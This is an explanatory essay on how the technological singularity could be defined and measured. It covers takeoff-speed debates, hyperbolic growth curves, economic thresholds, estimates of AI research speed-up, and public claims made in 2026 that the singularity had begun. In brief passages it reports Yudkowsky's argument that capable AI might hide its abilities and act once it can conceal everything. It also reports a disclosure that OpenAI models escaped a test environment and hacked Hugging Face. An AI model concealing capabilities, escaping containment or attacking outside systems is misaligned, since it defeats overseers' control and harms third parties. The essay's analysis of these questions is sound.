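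Chalmers accepts that limited resources stop most feedback loops in nature, but expects there to be enough energy for many generations of AI+. This does not answer the objection about experiments, which take time even when energy is plentiful. But slow experiments would mainly delay superintelligence. Here is how long 49 generations would take under three assumptions:

| Time per generation | Time until AI is over 100 times as intelligent |
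|---|---|
| Always two years | 98 years |
| Two years at first, then half as long each time | Just under 4 years |
| The same, but never less than six months | 26.5 years |

In what Chalmers calls a speed explosion, each generation of AI researchers also thinks twice as fast as the last, so each generation takes half as long. He treats this as logically independent of the intelligence explosion. If each generation takes at least six months, superintelligence still arrives within decades, as his argument requires. But if acceleration means shrinking doubling times, progress stops accelerating after about three years, so the visible phase could end more than two decades before superintelligence arrives.

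Chalmers's argument assumes that the intelligence of different systems can be compared. In an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci complained that Chalmers refused in a talk to define AI, AI+ or AI++. Chalmers's 2010 paper does define them, but only by comparison with the intelligence of humans and mice. He concedes that the argument can fail if intelligence is measured on a different scale, such as a logarithmic one.

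Chalmers therefore restates the argument without relying on the concept of intelligence. Suppose there is some ability *G*, such as programming, and that greater *G* makes a system proportionately better at creating systems with even more *G*. Suppose also that another ability, *H*, rises whenever *G* rises far enough. If people can create systems with more *G* than they have, *G* will explode and *H* will rise too. This version doesn't need a single scale of intelligence, but its conclusion is weaker, because programming ability could explode while the ability to judge people barely improves. Chalmers lists "to take over the world" among the abilities people care about and says it is an open question whether any of them would rise with *G*. His argument could therefore be correct without implying a godlike AGI.

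### Would people see it coming?

If visible acceleration comes before superintelligence, people who use the perceptual definition could treat the singularity as a warning that superintelligence is coming. Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), expects this order. In a 2018 essay, he argued that very powerful AI will have enormous effects before incredibly powerful AI arrives, so the most powerful systems would emerge in a world where "crazy stuff is already happening". For instance, he expected the world economy to double within four years before it ever doubles within one.

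*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* presents his reasoning as partly common sense: anyone who can build an impressive thing could probably have built a slightly less impressive version a little earlier. Yudkowsky, who answered the essay point by point in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), accepts that there will be earlier versions but denies that they must have similar effects. He thinks the world economy could stay on its usual trend until it ends abruptly. He gives several reasons:

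- Chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of the "brain tech" of humans, but nothing like 10 percent of their impact.
- Laws and slow institutions limit the effects of weaker AI. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day hardly helps if approval takes months.
- An AI that can hide 95 percent of what it is doing has reason to wait. One that can hide everything has reason to act.
- Self-improvement may have a threshold, as a nuclear chain reaction does.

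Christiano responds to the comparison with chimpanzees by arguing that evolution was not trying to make chimpanzees useful, whereas AI companies are trying to make AI useful, so AI's usefulness should rise more smoothly. Yudkowsky replies that humans still show that a small change in design can produce a huge gain in general ability, and that AI researchers could come across such a change too.

His comparison with a nuclear reaction is less convincing. If each neutron produces 1.001 more on average, just above the threshold, their number doubles in 693 generations. That is quick in a reactor because each generation lasts a tiny fraction of a second. If a generation of AI systems took two months, the same doubling would take more than a century. Crossing the threshold leads to a sudden explosion only if generations are very short or the gain per generation soon becomes much larger.

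His point about hiding matters more here because the perceptual definition depends on what people can see. If the most capable systems conceal their abilities, or a company keeps them in its laboratory, public progress could look normal until it is too late. Yudkowsky expects the decisive system to be a research prototype far ahead of anything on sale.

The perceptual definition therefore gives people a warning only if Christiano is right that dramatic change comes first. He does not have to be right about the economy, because people could be warned by watching AI progress speed up even if output stayed on trend. The speed-up that Epoch AI found in 2024 cannot settle the dispute, because Yudkowsky also expects that people will be able to find precursors in hindsight.

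Even if Christiano is right, people could have little warning. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes Tom Davidson's model, in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year. If the acceleration starts at 20 percent and takes a year to become undeniable, people have at most three years to prepare for significantly superhuman AI.

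### Should the definition require superintelligence?

If the definition required superintelligence as well as visible acceleration, only one of the four worlds, the open explosion, would count as a singularity. "Singularity" would then mean almost the same as "intelligence explosion". In his reply to critics, Chalmers uses the two terms interchangeably. The terms would still differ slightly, because human researchers could bring about a visible rise to superintelligence without help from AI.

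A definition that required superintelligence would be harder to apply. People can check whether a system beats the best experts, but once it gets every answer on their tests right, the tests no longer show how far it surpasses those experts. The start of the singularity would also no longer warn people that superintelligence was coming. If the acceleration became undeniable in 2031 and superintelligence arrived in 2033, the singularity would not start until 2033.

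A definition based on what people can see is therefore better if it leaves superintelligence optional. The drawback is that a fast but otherwise ordinary technological boom also counts. Someone who says in 2031 that the singularity has begun could be right even if progress levels off three years later and nobody ever builds a godlike AGI.

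## Definitions by numbers

Quantitative definitions are appealing mainly because people who disagree about whether an acceleration is undeniable can still agree that a growth rate has passed 30 percent. Some policies also require a numerical threshold, such as the speed limit on the growth of AI capabilities that GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* lists among the measures governments could take.

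Most quantitative definitions use a curve that reaches infinity, the growth of the world economy, or how much AI speeds up AI research.

### Curves that reach infinity

The simplest equation for hyperbolic growth is

*dx/dt = k · x^(1+e)*

Here *x* is the growing quantity, *k* is a positive constant and *e* is the strength of the feedback. The growth rate is *k · x^e*. If *e* is 0, this rate never changes and growth is exponential. If *e* is above 0, the rate rises as *x* rises. Starting from *x₀*, the solution is

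*x(t) = x₀ / (1 − e·k·x₀^e·t)^(1/e)*

The part in brackets shrinks to zero, and *x* reaches infinity, at time

*T = 1 / (e·k·x₀^e)*

With *e* = 1, *k* = 0.1 and *x₀* = 1, the solution is 1/(1 − 0.1*t*) and the end date is ten years away. The last column shows an exponential with the same start and the same initial growth rate of 10 percent a year:

| Years | Hyperbolic curve | Exponential curve |
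|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 9 | 10 | 2.5 |
| 9.9 | 100 | 2.7 |
| 10 | Infinite | 2.7 |

Halfway to the end date, the two curves are still close enough that noisy data might not tell them apart.

The end date depends on only two numbers, *e* and the starting growth rate, *k·x₀^e*. *T* is 1 divided by their product. The growth rate is easy to measure, but *e* can be inferred only from how the growth rate changes. If growth starts at 10 percent a year, the model reaches infinity in 10 years when *e* is 1, 100 years when *e* is 0.1 and 1,000 years when *e* is 0.01.

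*A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* applies the equation to AI. As an illustration, it measures AI by processor speed, which doubles every 18 months, and assumes that the human brain is 100 times as powerful as the best machine. As long as people design the machines, growth stays exponential, and AI overtakes people after 10 years (the paper's weak singularity). AI then takes over the design work, *e* jumps from 0 to 1, and the curve reaches infinity 2.2 years later (the strong singularity).

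Misjudging the power of the brain by a factor of ten moves these dates by only five years, but the choice of *e* matters much more. If *e* rises only to 0.1, the second stage takes about 22 years instead of 2.2, and if it stays at 0, the strong singularity never comes. The paper acknowledges that the present trend cannot determine the value of *e*. While people design AI, the designers' intelligence stays constant, so the data do not show what would happen if it rose.

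#### The population curve that ended in 2026

The best-known curve of this kind described people, not machines. Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*, fitted estimates of world population from the previous two thousand years with the formula

*N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99*

where *t* is the calendar year. The exponent is almost 1, which makes *e* almost 1 too. Here is how the curve compares with the actual population:

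| Date | Curve (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |
| 13 November 2026 | Infinite | About 8.3 |

For three decades after the article appeared, population was slightly above the curve. But its growth rate peaked at a little over 2 percent a year in the 1960s and has since fallen below 1 percent as people have had fewer children. By 2016, matching the curve would have required growth of about 9 percent a year, which is faster than humans can reproduce.

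David Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, fitted a related curve to world output since 10,000 BCE. His model includes random shocks, so it gives a range of dates when output would become infinite, with a median of 2047. Roodman took the result as a sign that long-run growth is unstable, and did not expect output to actually become infinite.

Recent growth fits such a curve poorly. On a hyperbolic curve without shocks, the growth rate is 1 divided by the product of *e* and the years left. With 21 years left and *e* equal to 1, output should be growing by almost 5 percent a year, and by more if *e* is smaller. It is growing by about 3 percent. Random shocks can explain a temporary shortfall, but a longer one would be evidence against the curve.

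#### Does anything grow this way?

In Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, the computer scientist Ed Felten wrote that he knew of no theoretical basis for expecting a literal singularity. His main reason was that virtually nothing in nature or society grows faster than exponentially. This claim is stronger than the common objection that nothing real becomes infinite, because it also excludes finite quantities whose doubling times keep shrinking.

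A comment under the post, signed Paul Christiano, disputes the stronger claim. Population growth rose from 0.001 percent a year to 0.01, 0.1 and then 1 percent, so the doubling time fell from about 69,000 years to 70. According to the comment, growth rates cannot rise forever, but the question is whether they can reach 10 or 100 percent a year, which most people would call a singularity.

Sandberg treated an infinity as the point where a model stops applying, and the finite-time paper quotes the physicists Johansen and Sornette, who think it foreshadows "an important transition or change of regime". For population, the finite-time paper places that change around 1970, more than half a century before the curve's end date. The end date therefore gives only the latest time by which the curve must fail. Anyone who used it as a definition would have announced a population singularity in November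 2026, when growth was far slower than in the 1960s.

Growth can also keep speeding up without ever reaching infinity, as Kurzweil's double exponential does. Toby Ord, in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), argues that a vertical asymptote is harder to reach than recent economic models suggest, because the time for one trip around the feedback loop must shrink towards zero. For example, if every generation of AI takes three months to build, and successive generations multiply capability by 2, 4, 8 and so on, capability rises about a thousandfold in one year and 69-billion-fold in two, but remains finite on every date. A definition that requires a finite-time singularity would exclude this case, though hardly anyone living through it would want it excluded.

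Anyone can fit a hyperbola to public data within minutes of its release, but no measurement can ever confirm that the quantity becomes infinite. The predicted date of the singularity also depends on the series, starting year and type of curve chosen.

### Thresholds for economic output

Definitions based on economic output avoid infinity by specifying a growth rate or a doubling time. If output grows by a fraction *g* every year, its doubling time in years is

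*D = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)*

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Where it matters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08% | About 900 years | Farming societies |
| 3% | 23 years | The world economy now |
| 19% | 4 years | Christiano's slower doubling |
| 30% | 2.6 years | The usual threshold for explosive growth |
| 100% | 1 year | Christiano's faster doubling |

In *Economics of the Singularity* (2008), the economist Robin Hanson divided history into growth modes, each roughly exponential. The hunter-gatherer economy doubled about every 250,000 years, the farming economy about every 900 years and the industrial economy about every 15 years. On this view, a singularity is a jump from one mode to the next, and there have already been two since hunting began. The jump to farming made growth almost 280 times as fast, and the jump to industry made it another 60 times as fast. Another jump of similar size would cut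 the doubling time from 15 years to between three weeks and three months.

Hanson and Roodman describe much the same history, but Hanson sees a few exponentials with sudden jumps between them, while Roodman sees a single accelerating process. Epoch AI faced a similar choice when it compared separate straight lines with bending curves for its capability index. The choice is harder for world output because estimates for most of history are rough, and two jumps are a very small sample from which to predict a third.

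Christiano predicts that output will double within four years before it doubles within one, and he uses the same condition to define a slow takeoff. The four-year doubling must be complete before the one-year doubling begins. If output grew by 3 percent a year until the end of 2039 and then doubled during 2040, it would also have doubled over the four years from 2037 to 2040. Takeoff would still be fast, because those four years would not have ended before the one-year doubling began. If output instead grew by 5, 15, 25 and 33 percent in successive years, it would double in four years without doubling in any one of them, and takeoff would be slow.

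People can use this definition to identify which kind of takeoff has occurred, but not when the singularity starts. Someone could treat the four-year doubling as a signal of the start, but in the second example nobody could confirm the doubling until growth had reached 33 percent.

Tom Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) sets the threshold for explosive growth at 30 percent a year, about ten times the present rate. The threshold is a round number, and nothing special happens at 30 percent that would not happen at 25. At 20 percent a year, world output would double in less than four years, which has never happened, but that growth would not count as explosive.

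#### Nordhaus's tests

William Nordhaus, an economist who won the Nobel Prize for his work on climate change, looked for signs that would appear before such growth. His *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, first circulated in 2015, defines the singularity as a sharp acceleration of economic growth driven by computing and AI. The finite-time paper points out that he did not distinguish between growth that reaches infinity and growth that becomes much faster but stays finite.

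Nordhaus argues that the outcome depends on how easily information can replace other goods and other inputs to production. If the price of computing halves and people buy three times as much, they spend 50 percent more on it, and this fast-improving sector makes up a growing share of the economy. If they buy only 60 percent more, they spend 20 percent less. The economy then depends increasingly on whatever computing cannot replace, and its growth stays slow however cheap computing becomes.

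From this, Nordhaus derived seven tests, including whether productivity growth is rising and whether owners of capital receive a growing share of income. Five gave evidence against an approaching singularity. In the other two, the trend was toward a singularity, but so slow that the economy would need roughly another century to reach it.

His data predate ChatGPT, so they provide little evidence about present-day AI. The tests are still useful because they check for changes that should come before explosive growth. Repeating them every year might provide a warning that a 30 percent threshold could not.

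#### Growth in 2026

World output is still growing by about 3 percent a year, so no threshold in the table is close. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten said AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years. Even if every firm in the world achieved that, annual growth would rise by only about half a percentage point.

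Output figures also leave out some of AI's benefits to people. If a free chatbot saves someone an hour of searching, the benefit may never be counted. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that consumers gain substantially more from chatbots than the companies earn from them.

National statistical offices publish measures of output, and bodies such as the International Monetary Fund add them up. First estimates usually take weeks or months, and revisions continue for years. If AI systems improve long before firms reorganise around them, the effect on output will show up in these figures even later.

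### How much AI speeds up AI research

If AI research accelerates first, measuring the research directly should give an earlier answer. The quantity of interest is the research speed-up attributable to AI:

*speed-up = pace of progress with AI's help / pace of progress without it*

The paces with and without AI must assume the same researchers and computing power. If a company's models gain 15 points a year on a capability index, and would gain 10 without AI's help, the speed-up is 1.5. But nobody observes the pace without AI, because every leading company uses AI in its research.

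Companies report other figures instead. Cunningham and colleagues collected several of them, as did Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

| Figure | Value | Why it is not the speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's approved code that AI writes | Over 80% in May 2026 | Writing code is only part of research |
| Share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completes with only high-level supervision | 26% in August 2026, up from 1% in March | It does not show how much faster the work went |
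| Code merged per Anthropic engineer per day | About 8 times as many lines as in 2024 | More code need not mean more progress |
| Productivity gain that Anthropic staff reported in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview | About 4 times | Staff may misjudge it, and it covers only their own tasks |
| Productivity gain that technical workers reported to METR | 1.4 to 2 times | The same |

The parts of the work that AI does not speed up limit the overall gain, as slow training runs do. If writing code takes half of a researcher's time, even instant coding would at most double the researcher's speed.

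People can also be wrong about their own productivity. Cunningham and colleagues think Anthropic's figure of 4 is very likely too high, and cite an influential 2025 study that found AI reduced engineers' productivity.

Anthropic's own threshold is a sustained doubling of the pace of AI progress, so that each year brings what would previously have taken two years. METR estimated that the company's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before, which is close to this threshold, but the true figure could be above or below 2.

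The speed-up from AI is smaller than 1.9, since METR credited AI with most but not all of the increase. For example, if AI caused two-thirds of the increase, progress without AI would have been 1.3 times as fast as before. Dividing 1.9 by 1.3 gives a speed-up of about 1.5. A single year is also a short time for judging whether an increase is sustained.

A doubled pace would not mean that AI had taken over the research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves "recursive self-improvement" for a system that can design and develop its own successor without human help, and adds, "We are not there yet." The system card for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also suggests that AI has not reached that point. According to Chan and colleagues, the model still fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days.

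### When feedback sustains itself

A factor of two is as arbitrary as 30 percent. Cunningham and colleagues look for a natural boundary instead. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that AI systems can keep going without growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. They avoid the term "recursive self-improvement" because its meaning varies. Two of them explain in a note for METR (2026) that some people apply it to any feedback from AI to AI research, others only to feedback strong enough to produce faster-than-exponential growth, and others only to research that no longer needs people.

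The model centres on algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers need less computing power to train an AI model of a given ability. By 2026, training a model to match GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, took about 700 times less computing power. Past discoveries can make the next ones easier or harder to find, and better algorithms produce more capable AI, which helps to find further improvements.

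The model describes each link by an elasticity, the percentage change in a result when its cause rises by 1 percent. Where one link feeds into another, their elasticities multiply. The acceleration sustains itself if

*a + b·c > 1*

where *a* is the direct effect of efficiency on the rate of new improvements, *b* is the effect of AI capability on that rate and *c* is the effect of efficiency on AI capability. With *a* = 0.3, *b* = 0.5 and *c* = 1, the total is 0.8, so the growth rate gradually falls. If AI becomes more useful to researchers and *b* rises to 0.8, the total is 1.1 and the growth rate rises.

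This is the hyperbolic equation again, with the total in place of 1 + *e*. If the total stayed above 1 by a constant amount, efficiency would reach infinity at a finite date. Cunningham and colleagues use the term "intelligence explosion" only for cases where AI capabilities reach infinity in finite time. They expect the elasticities to change over time, so an acceleration can sustain itself for a while and then fade.

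The boundary at 1 is natural, but growth may change little when the total crosses it. If efficiency is tripling every year when the total reaches 1.01, the curve's end date is still 91 years away, and growth would be almost indistinguishable from an exponential for a long time. At a total of 1.5, with the same growth rate, the end date would be less than two years away.

#### Has AI research crossed the boundary?

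To estimate where things stand, Cunningham and colleagues rewrite the condition as a product of three numbers that must exceed 1:

1. The return to research is the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. Both have roughly tripled every year, so the return is about 1.
2. The second number is how much research effort rises with each extra point on Epoch AI's index. Nobody has measured it well.
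3. The third is how much the index rises with algorithmic efficiency. The estimate is 6.5, which means that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points.

The product exceeds 1 only if the second number is above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each point on the index must make research about 15 percent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would reach the threshold if switching to Opus 4.8 made its research about 15 percent more productive.

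The paper calculates the actual gain per point from the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported. Anthropic's models improved by 16 points between February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was still unclear, and Claude Opus 4.8. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, compounded, so the feedback is too weak to sustain an acceleration.

This conclusion depends heavily on the inputs. The paper lists several estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing, and each implies a different threshold if research effort still triples every year:

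| Growth of algorithmic efficiency per year | Gain in research productivity needed per index point |
|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 18% |
| 3 times (the paper's choice) | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 13% |
| 10 times | 7% |

Under the highest estimate, a gain of 9 percent per point would already be enough. But if AI has only doubled productivity, the gain is about 4 percent per point, which is too low in every row. Research effort may also be growing faster than before, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used to run AI coding tools grew 100-fold in six months.

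An average can also hide a recent crossing of the paper's threshold. If productivity doubled over the first 12 of the 16 points and doubled again over the last four, the average would still be 9 percent, but each of the last four points would have added about 19 percent, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been increasing. The METR note describes the calibration as very loose and says that an extended and rapid acceleration cannot be ruled out.

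They also give reasons why an acceleration might not last. AI may improve only some of the algorithms that training requires. If training has two stages that take 50 hours each, and AI makes one 100 times as efficient, the total falls from 100 hours to 50.5. Further gains in that stage would save at most half an hour. Better algorithms may also need more computing power to be useful. In an extreme version of the model, capability stops rising, however good the algorithms become, until developers train on more computers.

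#### What full automation might do

Chan and colleagues include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They define an intelligence explosion as an acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less, which does not require progress to become infinite. This definition covers a wide range of speeds. Fitting two years of progress into 11 months requires progress to be about 2.2 times faster, and fitting three years into one month requires it to be 36 times faster.

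Cunningham and colleagues estimate the feedback now, while people still do much of the research. Chan and colleagues ask what would happen after AI had taken over all of it. Their answer depends on *r*, the return to research effort. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and fades if *r* is below 1, when discoveries become harder faster than the AI workforce grows.

The cited estimates of *r* for three subfields of AI are between 1.2 and 1.9. If *r* stayed in this range and nothing else slowed progress, it would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

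Chan and colleagues accept that a software-driven explosion may be impossible if research experiments need proportionally more computing power as frontier training runs grow. The available data do not show whether they do. Other possible obstacles are the length of training runs, which can take three months or more, and tasks that may resist automation. Chan and colleagues regard the evidence as preliminary and sometimes mixed.

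They also judge that AI's contribution has not yet reached the threshold for an explosion but that newer systems are probably approaching it. They cite Cunningham and colleagues for this, so it does not independently confirm the 9 percent estimate.

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers feedback beyond software. Better AI could also design better chips, and AI with robots could build more chip factories. The table gives rough estimates for each type of explosion. The odds assume that AI has taken over the relevant work and that regulation or conflict does not interfere:

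| Type of explosion | What AI automates | Main delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Room to grow in effective computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI research | Months to train a new model | About 50% | 10¹² times |
| AI-technology | AI research and chip design | Many months to produce new chips | About 75% | 10¹⁸ times |
| Full-stack | All of this and chip production | Years to build factories | About 90% | 10²³ times |

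The odds for software are close to even because the evidence is so uncertain. Forethought's central estimate is that each doubling of research effort produces 1.2 doublings of software efficiency, but the range runs from 0.4 to 3.6. Progress accelerates only if this figure is above 1.

A full-stack explosion is the type most likely to accelerate, but also the slowest to start. In one of Forethought's scenarios, software and chip design are not enough on their own, and a full-stack explosion begins at about the pace of progress in 2020 to 2024. Feedback would already be strong enough to sustain an acceleration, but someone waiting for the pace to double would see nothing unusual at first. In another scenario, software efficiency rises rapidly by about a thousandfold and then progress slows, so a doubled pace would be easy to detect but would not last.

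#### Who has the data

Only AI companies can measure most of these quantities. Cunningham and colleagues' condition depends on how much the companies spend on running AI for their own research, but they found no public data on this. They ask companies to publish how fast their algorithmic efficiency is growing, how they divide research spending between staff, data and computing, and what share of technical advances AI produces. They also propose asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both. This would be much cheaper than a controlled experiment, but the answers would be guesses.

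Companies could collect such figures every week, but the public sees them only when a company decides to publish them. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest that governments consider mandatory reporting to officials and outside auditors. They note that existing rules either do not adequately cover companies' internal use of AI for research or do not specify what companies must report.

Even complete data on AI research would not show how the wider economy was changing. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. The feedback loop needs only the narrow kind. AI could therefore get better at AI research at an accelerating rate, and solve long-standing problems in mathematics, while the world economy kept growing by 3 percent a year. The singularity would then have begun as measured by research speed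 but not by output.

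## The claims of 2026 that the singularity has begun

Between January and October 2026, leading figures at four AI companies and the founders of a payments company said that the singularity had begun or was close. The meaning of "singularity" varied among them and among their critics.

### Musk, Hassabis and Altman

Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, was the first to make the claim, saying in January that "we have entered the singularity", as Kahn reports. On 22 July he posted "We are in the Singularity" on X. According to Axios, the reason he gave that summer was that AI is already superhuman at many things. This implies a definition based on ability, but a very loose one, because a pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic and Musk did not specify how many things AI has to be superhuman at.

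Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, was more careful. On 20 May, after Google's annual developer conference, he said humanity was standing "in the foothills of the singularity". Shivam reports that Hassabis described the current progress of AI agents as a dress rehearsal, so he saw the singularity as still to come. Marcus, who rejected the other claims, called "foothills" the safer word.

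Sam Altman's claim received the most attention. He said on the podcast *Relentless*, in an episode released on 25 July, "We're now, like, in the singularity." ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) took him to mean that AI can now improve itself, but the remarks it quoted include no definition of the singularity and no evidence that it has begun. In "The Gentle Singularity", he had claimed only a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement.

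The podcast came out days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some people treated the hack as evidence for Altman's claim, although he didn't offer it as such.

All three men lead companies that sell AI, so they gain if customers and investors believe them. But a financial interest doesn't determine which side someone takes. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that most of the industry depends on, dismissed talk of the singularity as "made up", according to The Week. He had said in March that AGI had effectively been achieved, so in his view AGI can exist without a singularity.

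### Stripe's 1 January

Stripe processes payments for more than 5 million businesses. In a letter to its investors on 19 August, Stripe (2026) called the singularity a fuzzy and perhaps overworked term, but wrote that "we decided that January 1st marked the beginning of the singularity". The founders had seen "a large inflection in long-run trends", such as a huge increase in the rate at which people start companies. Kahn quotes a stronger version, that "the world had entered the singularity", but the letter describes the company's decision about how to operate.

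Stripe had been using this date for months. In Stripe's *A conversation with Daniel Gross and Nat Friedman*, chief executive Patrick Collison said the company had opened its event the day before by declaring it day 119 of the singularity. Day 119 was 29 April if 1 January was day 1.

Like the perceptual definition, this claim treats the singularity as a phase, relies on a change that people can see and doesn't require superintelligence. But the definition requires AI progress to accelerate, and Stripe counted companies rather than measuring AI progress.

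Stripe gave Kahn more detailed figures. New sign-ups rose by 50 percent in a year, the biggest jump ever. The number of companies formed through Atlas, Stripe's service for setting up a company in Delaware, more than doubled. The median business that joined in 2026 earned 50 percent more than the median 2025 newcomer had at the same stage. Possible explanations include faster improvement in AI, wider use of it, and a change in the kind of customers Stripe attracted.

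The growth in Stripe's figures may reflect a change in its customers. Atlas now handles over a quarter of all new Delaware companies. If 1,000 companies were formed there in each of two years, and Atlas handled 130 in the first year and 260 in the second, its business would double with no increase in the number of new companies. The rise in median revenue could have a similar cause. Stripe's share of revenue from AI companies more than doubled in a year, and if more of its new customers sell AI products that are in high demand, the median rises even if other businesses do no better than before. Stripe accepts that innovative businesses are more likely to choose it, and gives this as one reason its customers grow faster than the economy.

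Stripe was also growing quickly before 2026. Its net revenue rose by 41 percent in the first half of 2026, but Axios' *Scoop* notes that the payments it processed had already grown by 34 percent in 2025. Although these are different measures, together they make the 2026 growth look less like a sudden break.

**Wider use of AI.** Kahn cites an analysis of US Census data, which does not depend on who chooses Stripe. The number of one-person firms has risen by 20 percent since 2025, while the number of larger new firms has stayed relatively flat. The Nasdaq Economic Institute's explanation, that AI agents let founders manage without their first employees, fits this pattern. So something probably changed outside Stripe too, although this rise is much smaller than a doubling.

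AI use can spread even if the technology stops improving, because people take time to discover what existing systems can do. New products can also make an existing model far more useful. Nat Friedman, an investor who works at Meta, told Collison that he had connected OpenClaw, software that lets an AI model act as a personal agent, to the cameras in his house. On 29 January, it told him to walk to the kitchen and drink a bottle of water, watched him do it and sent him a picture with the words "Good job." Friedman was startled, and attributed what it did to both the underlying model and the new way of using it.

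Epoch AI's capability index has no visible break at the start of 2026, where one should appear if AI had started to improve faster in January. Stripe's figures are therefore better evidence of increased AI use than of faster AI progress.

Daniel Gross, who also works at Meta, suggested another reason to date the singularity to the first quarter: safety fears had started to limit how fast large businesses adopted AI. This may show that AI had become powerful enough to worry them, but it doesn't measure the speed of AI progress either. Friedman agreed that the singularity had begun but called this "the slow part", because the people who improve the models still hold meetings, make mistakes and need sleep.

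Stripe profits from AI's growth. In the same letter, it announced its largest acquisition, OpenRouter, which directs customers' requests to different AI models, for a price that Axios reported as more than $8 billion. Investors who believe that the singularity has begun are more likely to approve of the purchase. But Stripe could be right to prepare early even if the acceleration is still deniable, because a company that waited for certainty might build its products too late.

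### Clark's lecture to the IMF

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made the most detailed case in a lecture on 17 October to economists and officials at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank in Bangkok. In *Import AI 477*, Clark (2026) described the singularity as a time when AI drastically speeds up science and technology, "making things move so quickly that it is hard for humans to keep up". He said, "The singularity is here," and wrote in his introduction to the published text that it was in its early stages.

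Clark's definition, like the perceptual one, concerns how fast things move and how people experience it. But he means the pace of science as a whole, not just of AI. He also sets a higher bar for the experience, because people can see progress accelerate long before it becomes too fast to keep up with.

His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. For half a century, most countries have employed more and more researchers while the productivity of research has fallen.
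2. AI can now do some of this work. It is better and more efficient at programming than the vast majority of software engineers, and it has begun to contribute to mathematics, biology and laboratory work.
3. People can copy AI systems, so the research workforce could grow far faster than universities can train scientists.
4. Science as a whole will therefore speed up.

On the third step, Huxiu's *从记者到千亿富豪，“最牛文科生”赌中AI* (2026) reports that Clark compared today's roughly ten million researchers with a possible billion virtual ones. If research productivity halves every 15 years, this hundredfold increase in the workforce would make up for about a century of decline, assuming that the virtual scientists are as good as human ones and do not have to wait for the same laboratories.

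The main weakness is that the fourth step is a prediction. Clark told his audience to expect that the pace of science "will speed up" in the coming years, but by his own definition, the singularity begins only once that has happened. His examples from biology include drugs now in trials that were largely designed by AI, and viruses that researchers designed with its help. They show that AI can contribute to frontier research, but not that biologists are producing treatments faster than before.

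Clark also quoted Vinge, who wrote that progress will be much more rapid when "greater-than-human intelligence drives progress". Clark kept Vinge's idea of rapid progress but did not claim that AI had surpassed human intelligence overall. Vinge would probably have found Clark's evidence insufficient.

Clark has a great deal to gain from AI's growth. Forbes put his fortune at $15.5 billion, according to Huxiu, and he gave the lecture about a month before Anthropic's shares began trading. He acknowledged that he both narrates AI's progress and helps cause it. He also called for "unusual and serious rules" for AI, according to Report.az's *AI rapidly improving, could vastly boost US GDP, Anthropic's Clark tells policymakers* (2026). Such rules could restrict his own company.

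#### A $44 trillion economy

Clark said that US output could reach $44 trillion by 2030 according to one of Anthropic's internal models, and admitted that this "sounds very outlandish". The figure comes from the most extreme of three scenarios by the company's economists. Financial Express' *$44 trillion US economy by 2030?* gives the output in each scenario at 2025 prices. The last column below is calculated from the January 2026 starting point of $31 trillion shown in a chart in Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026).

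| Scenario | US output in 2030 | Compared with no AI | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | $33.6 trillion | – | 2.0% |
| Modest | $34.1 trillion | +1.6% | 2.4% |
| Substantial | $36.3 trillion | +8.3% | 4.0% |
| Extreme | $44.4 trillion | +32.4% | 9.4% |

In the extreme scenario, growth keeps rising and reaches 15.4 percent a year by 2030, according to NDTV Profit's *Claude-Parent's Stark Warning*. That is about half the 30 percent threshold for explosive growth, and below the 19 percent at which output doubles in four years. Even if the extreme scenario came true, someone who used either threshold would say in 2030 that the singularity had not begun.

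These thresholds usually apply to world output, which would rise more slowly. If the United States produced a quarter of the world's output and every other country kept growing by 3 percent, world growth would be about 6 percent.

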